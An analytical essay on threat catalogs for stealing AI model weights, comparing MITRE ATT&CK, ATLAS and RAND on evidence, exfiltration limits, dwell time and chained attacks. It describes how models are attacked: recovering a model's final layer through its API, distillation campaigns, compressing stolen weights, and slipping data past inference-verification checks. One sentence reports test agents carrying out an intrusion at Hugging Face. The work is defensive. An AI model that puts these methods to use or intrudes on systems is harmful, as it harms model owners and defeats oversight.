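Real intrusions give this view some support. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a common pattern in attacks on Kubernetes. The attacker runs code in a container, steals the container's Kubernetes identity, and uses it to gain more access in the cluster and the cloud. In one case, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in web software within two days of its disclosure and took cloud credentials and database passwords. Unit 42 mapped the pattern to existing ATT&CK techniques. An attack on an inference server could follow the same course, and most of the same defences would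 apply.

The NVIDIA toolkit flaws are a harder test of the matrices' coverage. MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) covers the result, and one of its five mitigations, keeping hosts up to date, is the right fix. Its advice not to run privileged containers would help less, because NVIDIAScape could work from an ordinary container by abusing the high privileges of NVIDIA's toolkit on the host.

The detection rules have the same limitation. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) recommends looking for containers that start with special privileges or attach sensitive parts of the host's file system. On Linux, it also recommends looking for unusual system calls from a container, followed by new activity on the host. A malicious image that exploited the toolkit might show only the last of these signs. A defender who knew about the toolkit would also watch what its helper programs load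 and run each time a container starts.

Some other signs of an attack are also less useful on ML clusters. MITRE's *Deploy Container* describes attackers who place a privileged container on a particular machine to escape it and reach the other containers there. A request for a particular machine might stand out on an ordinary web cluster, but it is weak evidence on a training cluster, where engineers often choose machines for their accelerators.

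A defender may learn more from the image's origin. To exploit the toolkit flaws, an attacker has to get a malicious image onto the machine. MITRE's *Build Image on Host* technique covers one way to do this, in which an intruder starts from a plain public image and adds malware to it on the victim's machine, where scanners are less likely to flag it. Guo and colleagues recommend tools that confirm a container comes from a trusted supplier. A company could refuse any image without this confirmation, which would block many malicious images without requiring a new ATT&CK entry.

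A specific entry is therefore worth adding when defenders would use it to check a different log or apply a different fix. By that standard, a separate technique for flaws in inference servers would add little, because defenders would still patch and isolate the servers and look for the usual signs of a break-in. A sub-technique for NVIDIA's toolkit would probably be too narrow, but a detection rule for it under Escape to Host would be useful.

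The case for adding a technique is stronger for job schedulers. An entry on spreading through a cluster's own scheduler would direct defenders to the job history, which they might not check when looking for lateral movement. In the second ShadowRay campaign, that history recorded the attackers' commands, including failed ones. The entry would also lead to a different fix, which is to require a login for the job interface and limit which machines each user's jobs can reach.

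The useful records for management controllers are on a separate network and in firmware logs that a server's ordinary security software can't access. A company that relied on the cloud matrix wouldn't know to collect them. A cloud customer usually can't collect them anyway and has to ask the provider what it monitors.

A specific entry for leftover accelerator memory would do more for prevention than for detection. A program that reads what the previous job left behind may look like any other program on the accelerator, and Guo and colleagues note that the speed and novelty of this hardware make suspicious activity difficult to spot. They also consider it unreasonable to install forensic tools on every node. Clearing the memory between jobs prevents these reads without having to detect them, though it takes some computing time.

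## What evidence does a threat need before it is listed?

ATT&CK has no technique for reading the data that a finished job leaves in a graphics processor, while RAND's list covers it under side-channel attacks. The two may differ because they require different evidence. When researchers disclosed the leak, they had demonstrated it, but nobody had reported an attacker using it.

MITRE and RAND require different kinds of evidence before they list a threat. The difference matters especially for model weights because very few weight thefts have become public.

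### Three admission rules

ATT&CK's content is "largely drawn from publicly reported incidents on suspected advanced persistent threat group behavior", according to Strom and colleagues' paper on its design. An advanced persistent threat is a well-resourced intruder, often working for a state, who pursues a target over a long period. Relying on reported incidents is meant to keep out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little.

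In practice MITRE is more flexible than that. It also accepts published research by red teams, who attack networks with the owner's permission, because real intruders sometimes adopt their methods. Strom and colleagues distinguish four grades of evidence:

- Reported: public sources describe real use.
- Reported, non-public: private sources describe real use, and public sources show that the technique exists.
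- Underreported: attackers are probably using the technique, but the evidence is too sensitive to circulate.
- Unreported: no source describes real use, though researchers may have published the method.

MITRE can list a technique on evidence of any of these grades, using its discretion for the last two. It is stricter about claims that a particular group used a technique. Those claims need an open source that readers can evaluate, and MITRE doesn't accept leaked or classified information as a basis for them.

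For ATLAS, MITRE introduced a label in September 2025 that shows the strength of the evidence behind each technique:

- Feasible: the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

The ATLAS website now has a filter for these labels, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps users prioritise emerging and mature threats. A security team can use it to show only observed attacks, or keep the research results in view when planning years ahead. But a technique counts as "realized" after a single incident, so the label doesn't show how often attackers use it or whether it works against a well-defended company.

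MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, part of a website built from ATLAS and other public data, lists the malicious package in PyTorch in 2022 as an incident and Brown University researchers' 2019 reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 as an exercise.

RAND listed an attack vector if its researchers had found evidence that attackers had used it successfully against real digital systems, if most of the experts who commented on it called it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed but the evidence wasn't public. RAND used the second condition for several AI-specific vectors and the third for a few advanced methods used by states.

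| Catalog | Usual evidence | Can it include a threat nobody has publicly reported in use? | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Public reports of intrusions | Yes, at MITRE's discretion | The reports MITRE cites |
| ATLAS | Research, tests and incidents | Yes, as feasible or demonstrated | The label and the case studies |
| RAND | Real attacks on any digital system | Yes, on the judgement or testimony of experts | The published examples, but not the testimony |

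"Most of the experts who commented" may mean very few people. When RAND later asked its experts to estimate feasibility, most gave feedback on only a minority of the vectors. If they did the same at this stage, the majority for a specialised attack could have been two or three people.

### How many thefts of weights are public?

In 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. Meta and Mistral had each shared their model with outsiders before it leaked. A catalog of only observed weight thefts would therefore have had an entry for recipients who pass a file on, and almost nothing about hacking, spies or hardware.

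RAND counted only models that were among the most capable of their time. Including less capable models adds at least one real break-in. In October 2022, intruders got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and the files that soon circulated online included the weights of its image models.

RAND's count also ends in early 2024. In July of that year, files that appeared to be Meta's Llama 3.1 405B circulated online about a day before Meta released the model to everyone. The leak did little harm, since anyone could soon download the weights legally, but it is evidence that a model's large size doesn't stop people from copying and sharing it. At two bytes per weight, 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes.

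The second ShadowRay campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, is harder to classify. The attackers controlled machines that held proprietary models, but the researchers who found them didn't report that anyone had copied one. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume an intruder used a technique unless the report states it or nothing else could explain what happened. By that standard, the campaign doesn't count as a weight theft.

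The leaks at Meta, Mistral and NovelAI became known because somebody put the files online. A state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them, and it would run its copy on its own machines, where the developer couldn't see it. The count of publicly known cases therefore mostly measures how often people publish leaked weights and is weak evidence of how often spies steal them.

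MITRE's own method would not produce an ATT&CK matrix for AI weight theft. Strom and colleagues discuss fields with little or no reporting on attackers, such as building control systems. They consider a threat model for such a field valid and potentially useful, but it may include a lot of theory and red team work, so MITRE wouldn't call it ATT&CK. RAND's catalog is close to this description, although most of its vectors are known to have been used against other targets.

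### Evidence from thefts of other things

RAND lists attack methods based on evidence from other kinds of theft. Attackers have used these methods to steal passwords, source code and state secrets, so they could presumably use them to steal weights. For the few vectors where RAND had no direct evidence of real use, it gave analogous examples.

The inference is strong for the early steps of an attack, because a thief tricks an engineer out of a password in the same way whether the account opens a customer database or a checkpoint store. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it only helps the thief make progress against an average technology company with ordinary security. A stolen password at a casino or a retailer is good evidence that the same attack would meet that standard.

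The evidence is weaker for the last step, because most stolen secrets are much smaller than a frontier model. The criminal group LAPSUS$ published about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft source code in March 2022. It also claimed to have taken about a terabyte from Nvidia that February. Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee credentials and proprietary information, but not the amount. If the claim was true, even a loosely organised group can move files as large as a frontier model, though perhaps not out of a network that limits outgoing data.

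RAND cites some of the borrowed cases only to show that heavy spending on security doesn't prevent severe breaches. The victims include several American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet attackers got malware into an isolated Iranian plant and sabotaged its centrifuges, but they didn't need to get terabytes of data out, which could be the hardest part of stealing weights from an isolated cluster. The breaches of intelligence agencies are better evidence, because they involved stolen secrets and organisations that expected spies.

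RAND's examples are also nearly all successes, and RAND doesn't give the number of failed attempts. One success proves that an attack is possible, which is enough to justify listing it. But it is weak evidence of how likely the next attempt is to work, so the borrowed cases support RAND's list better than they support its feasibility scores.

### Why detected attacks may understate state operations

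RAND argues that a catalog based only on detected attacks would systematically underestimate what states can do. Most advanced persistent threats go undetected for years, and those that are discovered often aren't made public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND's appendix supports this with many examples of attacks that states developed years or decades before anyone else discovered them. The backdoor in the police radio standard TETRA, for example, was 28 years old when the public learned of it.

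Figures on the scale of state operations support the same conclusion. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The number came from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, without which outsiders would have had to guess. RAND also reports that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and cites estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. Budgets are evidence of effort, but a government can spend a lot on operations that fail.

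Strom and colleagues at MITRE write that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and that they take circumstantial evidence of unreported ones into account. So the two organisations disagree more about how much to infer from hidden attacks than about whether they occur.

The techniques that appear in a threat report also depend on who produced it. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public threat reports from 2022 and 2023. It found that companies that manage security or respond to incidents for clients report two to three times as many distinct techniques as sources that rely only on automated monitoring data or open sources. These companies may investigate each intrusion more thoroughly. Either way, a technique's absence from one kind of report is poor evidence that attackers don't use it.

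The argument gives a company good reason to expect attack methods that nobody has published, but no reason to believe in any particular one, because secrecy would hide a useless attack on accelerators just as well as a practical one. To list a specific unpublished method, RAND needs someone who has seen it used.

### Testimony that nobody outside can check

Readers can't examine unpublished testimony, so they can't tell whether an expert saw the technical evidence or heard about it from a colleague. Several experts may also share a source, particularly if they worked for the same government, and then their agreement adds little evidence.

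Bloomberg's Supermicro story would easily satisfy a rule that asked for several witnesses to an unpublished case, yet it remains unproven. Bloomberg said that 17 people, all unnamed, had confirmed the manipulation of hardware or other parts of the attacks. RAND was in a better position to judge its sources than Bloomberg's readers were, since its researchers knew who their experts were and could question them.

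A wrong account of an incident can still describe a real type of attack. Even if the Supermicro account is wrong, the leaked NSA document on intercepted network equipment shows that a state has tampered with hardware on its way to buyers. But MITRE's rule against leaked and classified material would exclude that document as evidence about a group. The rule keeps out claims that readers can't verify, but it also excludes some of the best evidence about states.

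RAND disregarded experts' feasibility estimates that existing evidence directly disputed, such as a claim that a class of attackers couldn't do something that several of its members had already done. This is sensible, but it mostly removes underestimates of what attackers can do, because a known attack can refute a claim that something is infeasible, while overestimates of a secret capability are much harder to refute.

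One compromise is to let a trusted organisation see evidence that the public can't. In a fact sheet on ATLAS, MITRE says it is building on its experience with protected or anonymised threat reporting. An AI company could use such a channel to share the details of an attempted theft without publishing its name or its weaknesses. Readers would still have to trust the organisation, but somebody other than the company would have examined the evidence.

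A weight-theft catalog could also adapt ATLAS's labels to show what kind of evidence supports each vector: observed thefts of weights, thefts of other things, research results, or testimony. A reader who distrusts unnamed officials could then ignore the vectors labeled as testimony and still use the rest.

### Where RAND's experts agreed

The experts' opinions differed most on attacks that are rare or little studied in public:

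| Subject | Number of vectors | Opinions on feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional computer intrusion (four categories) | 15 | Fairly similar, except on direct access to zero-days at scale |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Most agreed that feasibility was very uncertain |
| Nontrivial access, physical access, supply chain and human intelligence | 18 | Very varied, particularly on side channels |

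Across all vectors, RAND also found much closer agreement about attackers in OC1 to OC3, which range from amateurs to major criminal groups and insiders, than about the more capable operations in OC4 and OC5.

Agreement among security staff doesn't prove that their estimates are accurate, because they read many of the same public reports about phishing and unpatched software and would tend to reach similar estimates. But those reports describe a great many real attacks, so the shared opinion probably deserves more confidence than most of the others.

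The experts may have disagreed about states because those with access to secret information knew of attacks that the others considered impossible. In that case, a company should give those experts' opinions more weight. Or perhaps nobody knew much, and the experts were guessing from different starting points. Readers can't tell which happened from the rough average RAND published, because two experts who both choose 3 on the five-point scale produce the same average as one who chooses 1 and another who chooses 5.

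RAND rated eight of the 38 vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company needs specific protection against these eight only if it expects OC4 or OC5 attackers. These defences are the most expensive, and the case for paying for them depends on the estimates about which the experts agreed least.

### Model extraction and distillation since 2023

In May 2024, RAND listed extraction and distillation as separate attack vectors. Extraction recovers a model's actual weights from its answers, while distillation trains an imitation on those answers. The evidence for the two has since developed very differently.

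*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) had provided strong evidence for partial extraction two months earlier. The researchers recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries, and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

The method relies on linear algebra. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This produces a score for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens. Because all the scores come from only *h* numbers, the lists of scores lie in a space of *h* dimensions. By comparing enough of these lists, the researchers could work out *h* and then the matrix itself, though they couldn't distinguish it from equivalent matrices that differ by a change of coordinates.

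The experiment worked against a commercial product, but the researchers obtained only that layer, which is far from a whole model. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, *h* is 12,288 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the matrix contains about 618 million of the model's 175 billion weights, or roughly a third of one per cent. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

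Researchers had distilled models cheaply before AI companies accused competitors of doing it. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 to train a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic gave much more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*, Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to set out its reasoning step by step after it had answered, which would give a second model more to learn from than the answer alone.

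MITRE added the campaigns to ATLAS as an incident. PromptRiskDB's *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude* reproduces the seven-step case study, which reports a total of about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. That averages fewer than 700 queries per account, which an ordinary customer could easily make. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other traffic.

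In *Extract AI Model*, MITRE says that attackers may imitate a model to avoid paying for each query, but attackers now have other motives. The companies Anthropic accused are developers for whom queries were a cost of training, and they wanted their own models to match Claude at coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks.

PromptRiskDB's *Extract AI Model* lists the technique as realized, with the Claude campaigns as its case study. Despite the technique's name, that label covers only distillation in RAND's sense. RAND's decision to list distillation on the evidence available in 2024 now looks right. The public evidence for extraction is still much weaker, because Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of the weights, and the companies then changed the interfaces the researchers had used.

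The label also depends heavily on trust in Anthropic. The company could count the queries on its own systems, but it had to infer who sent them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that the attribution was based on internet addresses, request details, shared infrastructure and similar reports from industry partners. Outsiders can't examine most of this. Anthropic also couldn't watch the other companies train their models, so its evidence that they made the queries is stronger than its evidence of what they did with the answers.

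Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the three companies and supports American export controls on AI chips. ATLAS's most relevant "realized" label therefore has some of the same weakness as RAND's unpublished testimony, although Anthropic is named as the accuser and others can challenge it. Independent researchers could test part of the claim by comparing the accused companies' models with Claude, but those models might also give similar answers because they were trained on Claude's text from the public internet.

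## Which stages of an intrusion do the catalogs leave out?

Most of RAND's 38 vectors are ways of gaining access. None is mainly about researching the target, keeping that access, avoiding detection, searching the network or controlling compromised machines from outside. Only a few concern collecting the weights or sending them out, the two steps that complete the theft.

### The vectors along an intrusion

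The table places RAND's vectors beside the kill chain's stages and ATT&CK's 15 tactics. The placements are judgements, and some vectors could go in several rows.

| Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactics | RAND vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | None |
| Weaponization | Resource Development | Zero-days at scale; finding individual zero-days |
| Delivery and exploitation | Initial Access; Execution | Most of the list, including software flaws, social engineering, supply chain attacks and most physical and human vectors |
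| Installation | Persistence | None |
| Command and control | Command and Control | None |
| Actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation; Credential Access; Lateral Movement | Expanding illegitimate access; password guessing; exposed credentials; flaws in access control |
| Actions on objectives | Discovery | None |
| Actions on objectives | Collection | Additional copies; eavesdropping |
| Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Model extraction and distillation, which work through the model's answers; some side-channel and air-gap attacks |
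| Actions on objectives | Impact | None, because RAND excludes sabotage |
| No stage | Stealth; Defense Impairment | None |

A few vectors can also help with stages in the empty rows. For example, a planted device can give an attacker a lasting foothold, and a bribed engineer can search for checkpoints. But RAND lists both as ways to get a device or a person inside.

RAND left the other stages out on purpose, because it lists only steps that directly advance the attacker towards the weights. If an attacker runs code on an office computer that has no useful permissions, RAND doesn't count that as a success. By that logic, hiding the code there for a year wouldn't count either.

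RAND acknowledges that the rest of the kill chain matters, and says it influenced the security levels indirectly, through the experts' recommendations. The levels do include defences against every stage that the list neglects:

| Stage | One of RAND's measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Treat details of the weight security system as sensitive | SL4 |
| Persistence | Compare software in use with a clean reference copy | SL3 |
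| Stealth and Defense Impairment | Keep logs on hardware that prevents editing | SL4 |
| Discovery | Place decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights | SL3 |
| Command and control | Raise an alert for any communication outside a small set of understood uses | SL4 |
| Collection | Prevent stray copies of the weights or search for them regularly | SL2 |
| Exfiltration | Limit how much data can leave | SL3 to SL5 |

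The reasons for these measures are harder to trace. RAND normally puts a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the matching vector. Decoys have no matching vector, and therefore no feasibility score, so RAND placed them at SL3 based on the experts' general judgement. Many experts think decoys don't work at all.

The 2026 list for algorithmic insights covers collection better, with entries for surveillance, shoulder surfing and elicitation.

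### How long the transfer takes

RAND's description of its vectors includes getting the weights out, but none of its nine categories is for exfiltration. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes a related gap in general security standards, which lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight exfiltration.

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

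RAND's security levels would slow this down much further. At SL3, one way staff may work with the weights is through a server that runs any code they like but sends out less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware limits the data sent over all continuous connections out of the machine or data centre that holds a copy of the weights. RAND suggests a combined limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form, apart from weights sealed in specialised secure devices.

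The table shows how long a thief would need to steal a 2-terabyte model at each limit. The smaller sizes are for copies with a quarter or a sixteenth as many bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | 500 gigabytes | 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
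| 5 per cent of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 1 per cent of the weights a year (SL3, one option) | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |

The SL5 limit is a fixed amount, so it allows a larger share of a smaller model's weights to leave. For a 2-terabyte model it allows 30 per cent of the weights per year, and it equals SL4's 5 per cent only for a 12-terabyte model. But SL5 includes the SL4 measures, and several people have to approve anything that leaves.

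RAND's example quota for researchers at SL3 has a similar problem. It allows up to 50 accounts 1 gigabyte a month each. A thief with one account would need 167 years to take 2 terabytes, but a thief with all 50 would need 40 months. The accounts' combined quota is far above 1 per cent a year, so the company would also need a limit on the total.

### The case for a limit in hardware

In *Prevent Exfiltration*, a control in the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on data leaving the part of the network that holds the weights. The limit would still work if every other defence failed and nobody noticed the theft. They give no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on the attackers a company expects.

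The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the data the company needs to send out. To stay within the limit, a company can keep systems that need a lot of data inside the boundary, or strip a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them. Training spread over several sites is harder to fit within the limit and, according to *Security Architecture Overview*, may be infeasible or need very different methods.

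RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

The disagreement may partly reflect different uses of the machines, since a cluster that only trains models has much less to send out than one that serves the public. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) model a public service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or about 3 terabytes a day uncompressed. Under SL4's suggested limit, one protected setup with a 2-terabyte model could send out 100 gigabytes a year, so the service would need about 11,000 such setups.

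An intruder who controls many machines can also take a different piece of the weights from each. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of a model. Such a theft could finish before anyone could intervene, whereas a leak over days or weeks gives the security team time to respond. If the leak takes years, the model may no longer be worth having.

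Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence for public AI services, where an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A separate, trusted machine repeats the model's calculation with the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices, and checks whether the model would have produced each token. Rounding differences between machines leave some doubt about a few tokens, so a thief could still hide a little data in them.

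In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this check reduced the share of the traffic that could carry stolen data to under 0.5 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one. Because the check doesn't limit the amount of legitimate traffic, it may be more acceptable to a company with many customers.

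### Smaller copies and portable drives

A thief may not need the full file. RAND warns that a model can still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the usual 16. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and a quarter of their weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

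Brown and colleagues argue that thieves can compress a model much more than its owner would, because they can repair the damage with further training. In the researchers' simulation, compression cut the time needed to steal a model over a network from months to days.

The experiments behind this used small models. Brown and colleagues report compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights sixteenfold, which lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent after roughly tenfold compression and less repair training.

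They also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 160 for a model with 70 billion weights. But for that model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test how well the compressed model performed. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model still performs well after such compression.

Sixteenfold compression would still weaken several defences. It would cut Rinberg and colleagues' 200 days to less than two weeks, and the 20 years under the SL4 limit to 15 months. A company that calculates its limit from the full file size could therefore badly overestimate how much time it has.

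Limits on a network connection also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out, which Brown and colleagues exclude. At SL4, RAND bans digital devices near the protected setup. At SL5, each approved storage disc may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. A thief would have to remove 100 full discs, or seven if the copy were compressed sixteenfold, so inspecting what people carry would still matter.

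### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Sending out the weights may be the shortest part of the theft. It takes an afternoon on a fast connection, but an intruder may have spent months finding the checkpoints and gaining read access to them. During that time, a defender can notice unusual searches, new accounts or connections to an unfamiliar server. A company that planned its monitoring from RAND's vectors alone would mostly watch entry points and could miss these signs.

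Recent figures suggest that this period is often long. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated for clients. Intruders in the 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean technology workers. Some intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

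The espionage figure of 122 days is the most relevant to weight theft by a state, since the overall median includes criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. But it is probably too low for the most capable states, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody discovered.

RAND bases its claim that most advanced persistent threats go undetected for years on a 2017 RAND study, which measured how long software flaws stay secret rather than how long intruders stay in a network. Mandiant's figures are better evidence about detected intrusions, but neither source can show how long undetected ones last.

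Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days finishes unnoticed as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection each day. They assume that *p* is 0.1 per cent, which implies that half of all intruders would still be undetected after about 23 months. The table compares their value of *p* with the values that would produce Mandiant's medians.

| Length of transfer | *p* = 0.1 per cent | Median of 122 days | Median of 14 days |
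|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 hours | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |
| 18.5 days | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| 15 months | 63% | 7% | Under 1% |

These percentages are only illustrations. Mandiant's medians cover whole intrusions, and the transfer is just one part of an intrusion. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a busier attacker may be easier to notice, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the table shows that an output limit and good detection depend on each other. A limit that stretches the theft to 15 months helps much less if the company rarely finds intruders.

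A limit that slows the transfer also makes the stages missing from RAND's list more important. A thief who needs only 4.4 hours may not have to keep access through a restart or a password change. If the transfer takes 15 months, the thief has to keep access, stay hidden and control the transfer throughout, and ATT&CK has tactics for all of this.

Mandiant (2026) links the longer stays to edge devices, such as routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home. These devices typically lack standard monitoring. Kutscher describes intruders who capture passwords from traffic passing through them and never need to touch an employee's computer.

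The victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Companies that guard weights may have to rely on their own detection more than most other companies do, because outsiders would see few signs of the theft if the thief ran the stolen model privately.

Many companies keep logs for only 90 days. In at least half of Mandiant's espionage cases, the intruder had been inside for longer than that, so these companies would no longer have a record of the break-in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending those from network devices to central storage. If a company expects its output limit to make a theft take 15 months, it should keep logs for more than 15 months, because the break-in happens before the transfer.

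## What is lost when vectors are scored one at a time?

RAND scored each of its 38 vectors separately for each class of attacker, but a thief usually needs several vectors in a row. The scores don't show how likely a whole theft is, and multiplying them wouldn't show it either. RAND acknowledges part of the problem, noting that scores for isolated vectors don't account for an attacker's ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together".

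### What a score from 1 to 5 means

The scores run from 1 for low feasibility to 5 for high feasibility. Each one is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation by that class of attacker is to succeed. RAND asked its experts to assume the following:

- The victim is an average technology company with basic security, equivalent to SL1. If the vector is about defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company has that defence.
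- The attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if the attacker still needs other attacks to finish.
- The weakness has to exist, and the attacker has to be able to exploit it and willing to accept the cost and risk.
- The attacker is whichever member of the class is best at that attack.

RAND doesn't convert the scores into percentages. A score of 4 means an attack is more likely to succeed than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as likely, so the product of several scores has no clear meaning.

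Percentages wouldn't solve the problem either, because the score for an attacker's ability to exploit a weakness already includes the difficulty of any earlier attacks it depends on. Suppose a theft has three steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of success once the step before it has succeeded. The attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing the first step, 25 per cent of completing the second and 12.5 per cent of completing the third, which is the chance of the whole theft. An analyst who multiplied all three figures would count the earlier steps more than once and get 1.6 per cent.

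The assumption about the best attacker causes the opposite error. OC3 includes both criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The hackers may be best at exploiting software and the employees at reaching a locked room, so an analyst who combines their scores may describe an attacker who doesn't exist. The combination is realistic only if the two work together, as LAPSUS$ did with the employees it paid.

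### Three steps at even odds

Suppose a thief has to get into a company's network, take over an account that can read the weights, and send the file out, and that each step has a 50 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The whole plan then works 12.5 per cent of the time.

Suppose the thief has a second, independent route at each step, also with a 50 per cent chance of success. Both routes fail 25 per cent of the time, so the thief gets past each step 75 per cent of the time and completes the theft 42 per cent of the time. A thief with only the original plan could do slightly better by trying it five times, if the attempts were independent.

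| What the thief has | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, one attempt | 0.5³ | 12.5% |
| Two separate plans, one attempt at each | 1 − 0.875² | 23% |
| Two routes at every step, one attempt | 0.75³ | 42% |
| One plan, five attempts | 1 − 0.875⁵ | 49% |
| Two routes at every step, five attempts | 1 − 0.578⁵ | 94% |

The thieves in the second and third rows have the same six methods, each with the same chance of working. The third thief does much better because, when one method fails, they can switch to another and carry on from there. Scoring each method separately leaves out this ability to switch.

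RAND does note that many attempts make a success more likely than the score suggests. Further attempts are especially cheap for states. RAND points out that a state that already has a flaw it can exploit pays much less each time it uses it, whereas people often judge feasibility by what an attack would cost from scratch, such as $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. AI agents may make repeated attempts cheaper still, since in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

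### When the steps affect each other

The calculations above assume that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But a company that neglects one defence probably neglects others.

Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful. Each step works 90 per cent of the time against a careless company and 10 per cent of the time against a careful one. Each step still works 50 per cent of the time on average, but the three-step plan now works 36.5 per cent of the time, because it succeeds against 73 per cent of careless companies and almost no careful ones.

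| What the thief has | Independent steps | Careless and careful companies |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, one attempt | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Two routes at every step, one attempt | 42% | 49% |
| One plan, five attempts | 49% | 50% |

Extra routes and attempts add much less in the second case, because the thief soon gets into nearly every careless company and still fails against nearly every careful one. A company therefore learns little from an average score unless it knows whether it is careful or careless.

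Success at one step can also make the next step easier. If the stolen account can both read the weights and lift the limit on outgoing data, the third step is certain to succeed once the second has, and the chance of theft rises from 12.5 to 25 per cent.

A failed attempt can alert the company and make later attempts less likely to succeed. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, five attempts give the thief a 22 per cent chance overall, compared with 49 per cent if the chance stayed constant.

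Defences can depend on each other too. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for two independent layers of security. Two such layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would together let 1 per cent through. But if both rely on the same sign-in system, a thief who takes over an administrator's account may get past both, and up to 10 per cent of attacks could get through.

One of RAND's vectors, direct access to zero-days at scale, accounts for layered defenses because it is defined by how many flaws the attacker has. For the other vectors, experts had to judge each attack mostly by itself.

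### One operation under several vectors

The real attacks that RAND cites as evidence often chained several vectors together. RAND cites Stuxnet, for example, as evidence for at least three: individual zero-days, direct physical access and vendors with access to information.

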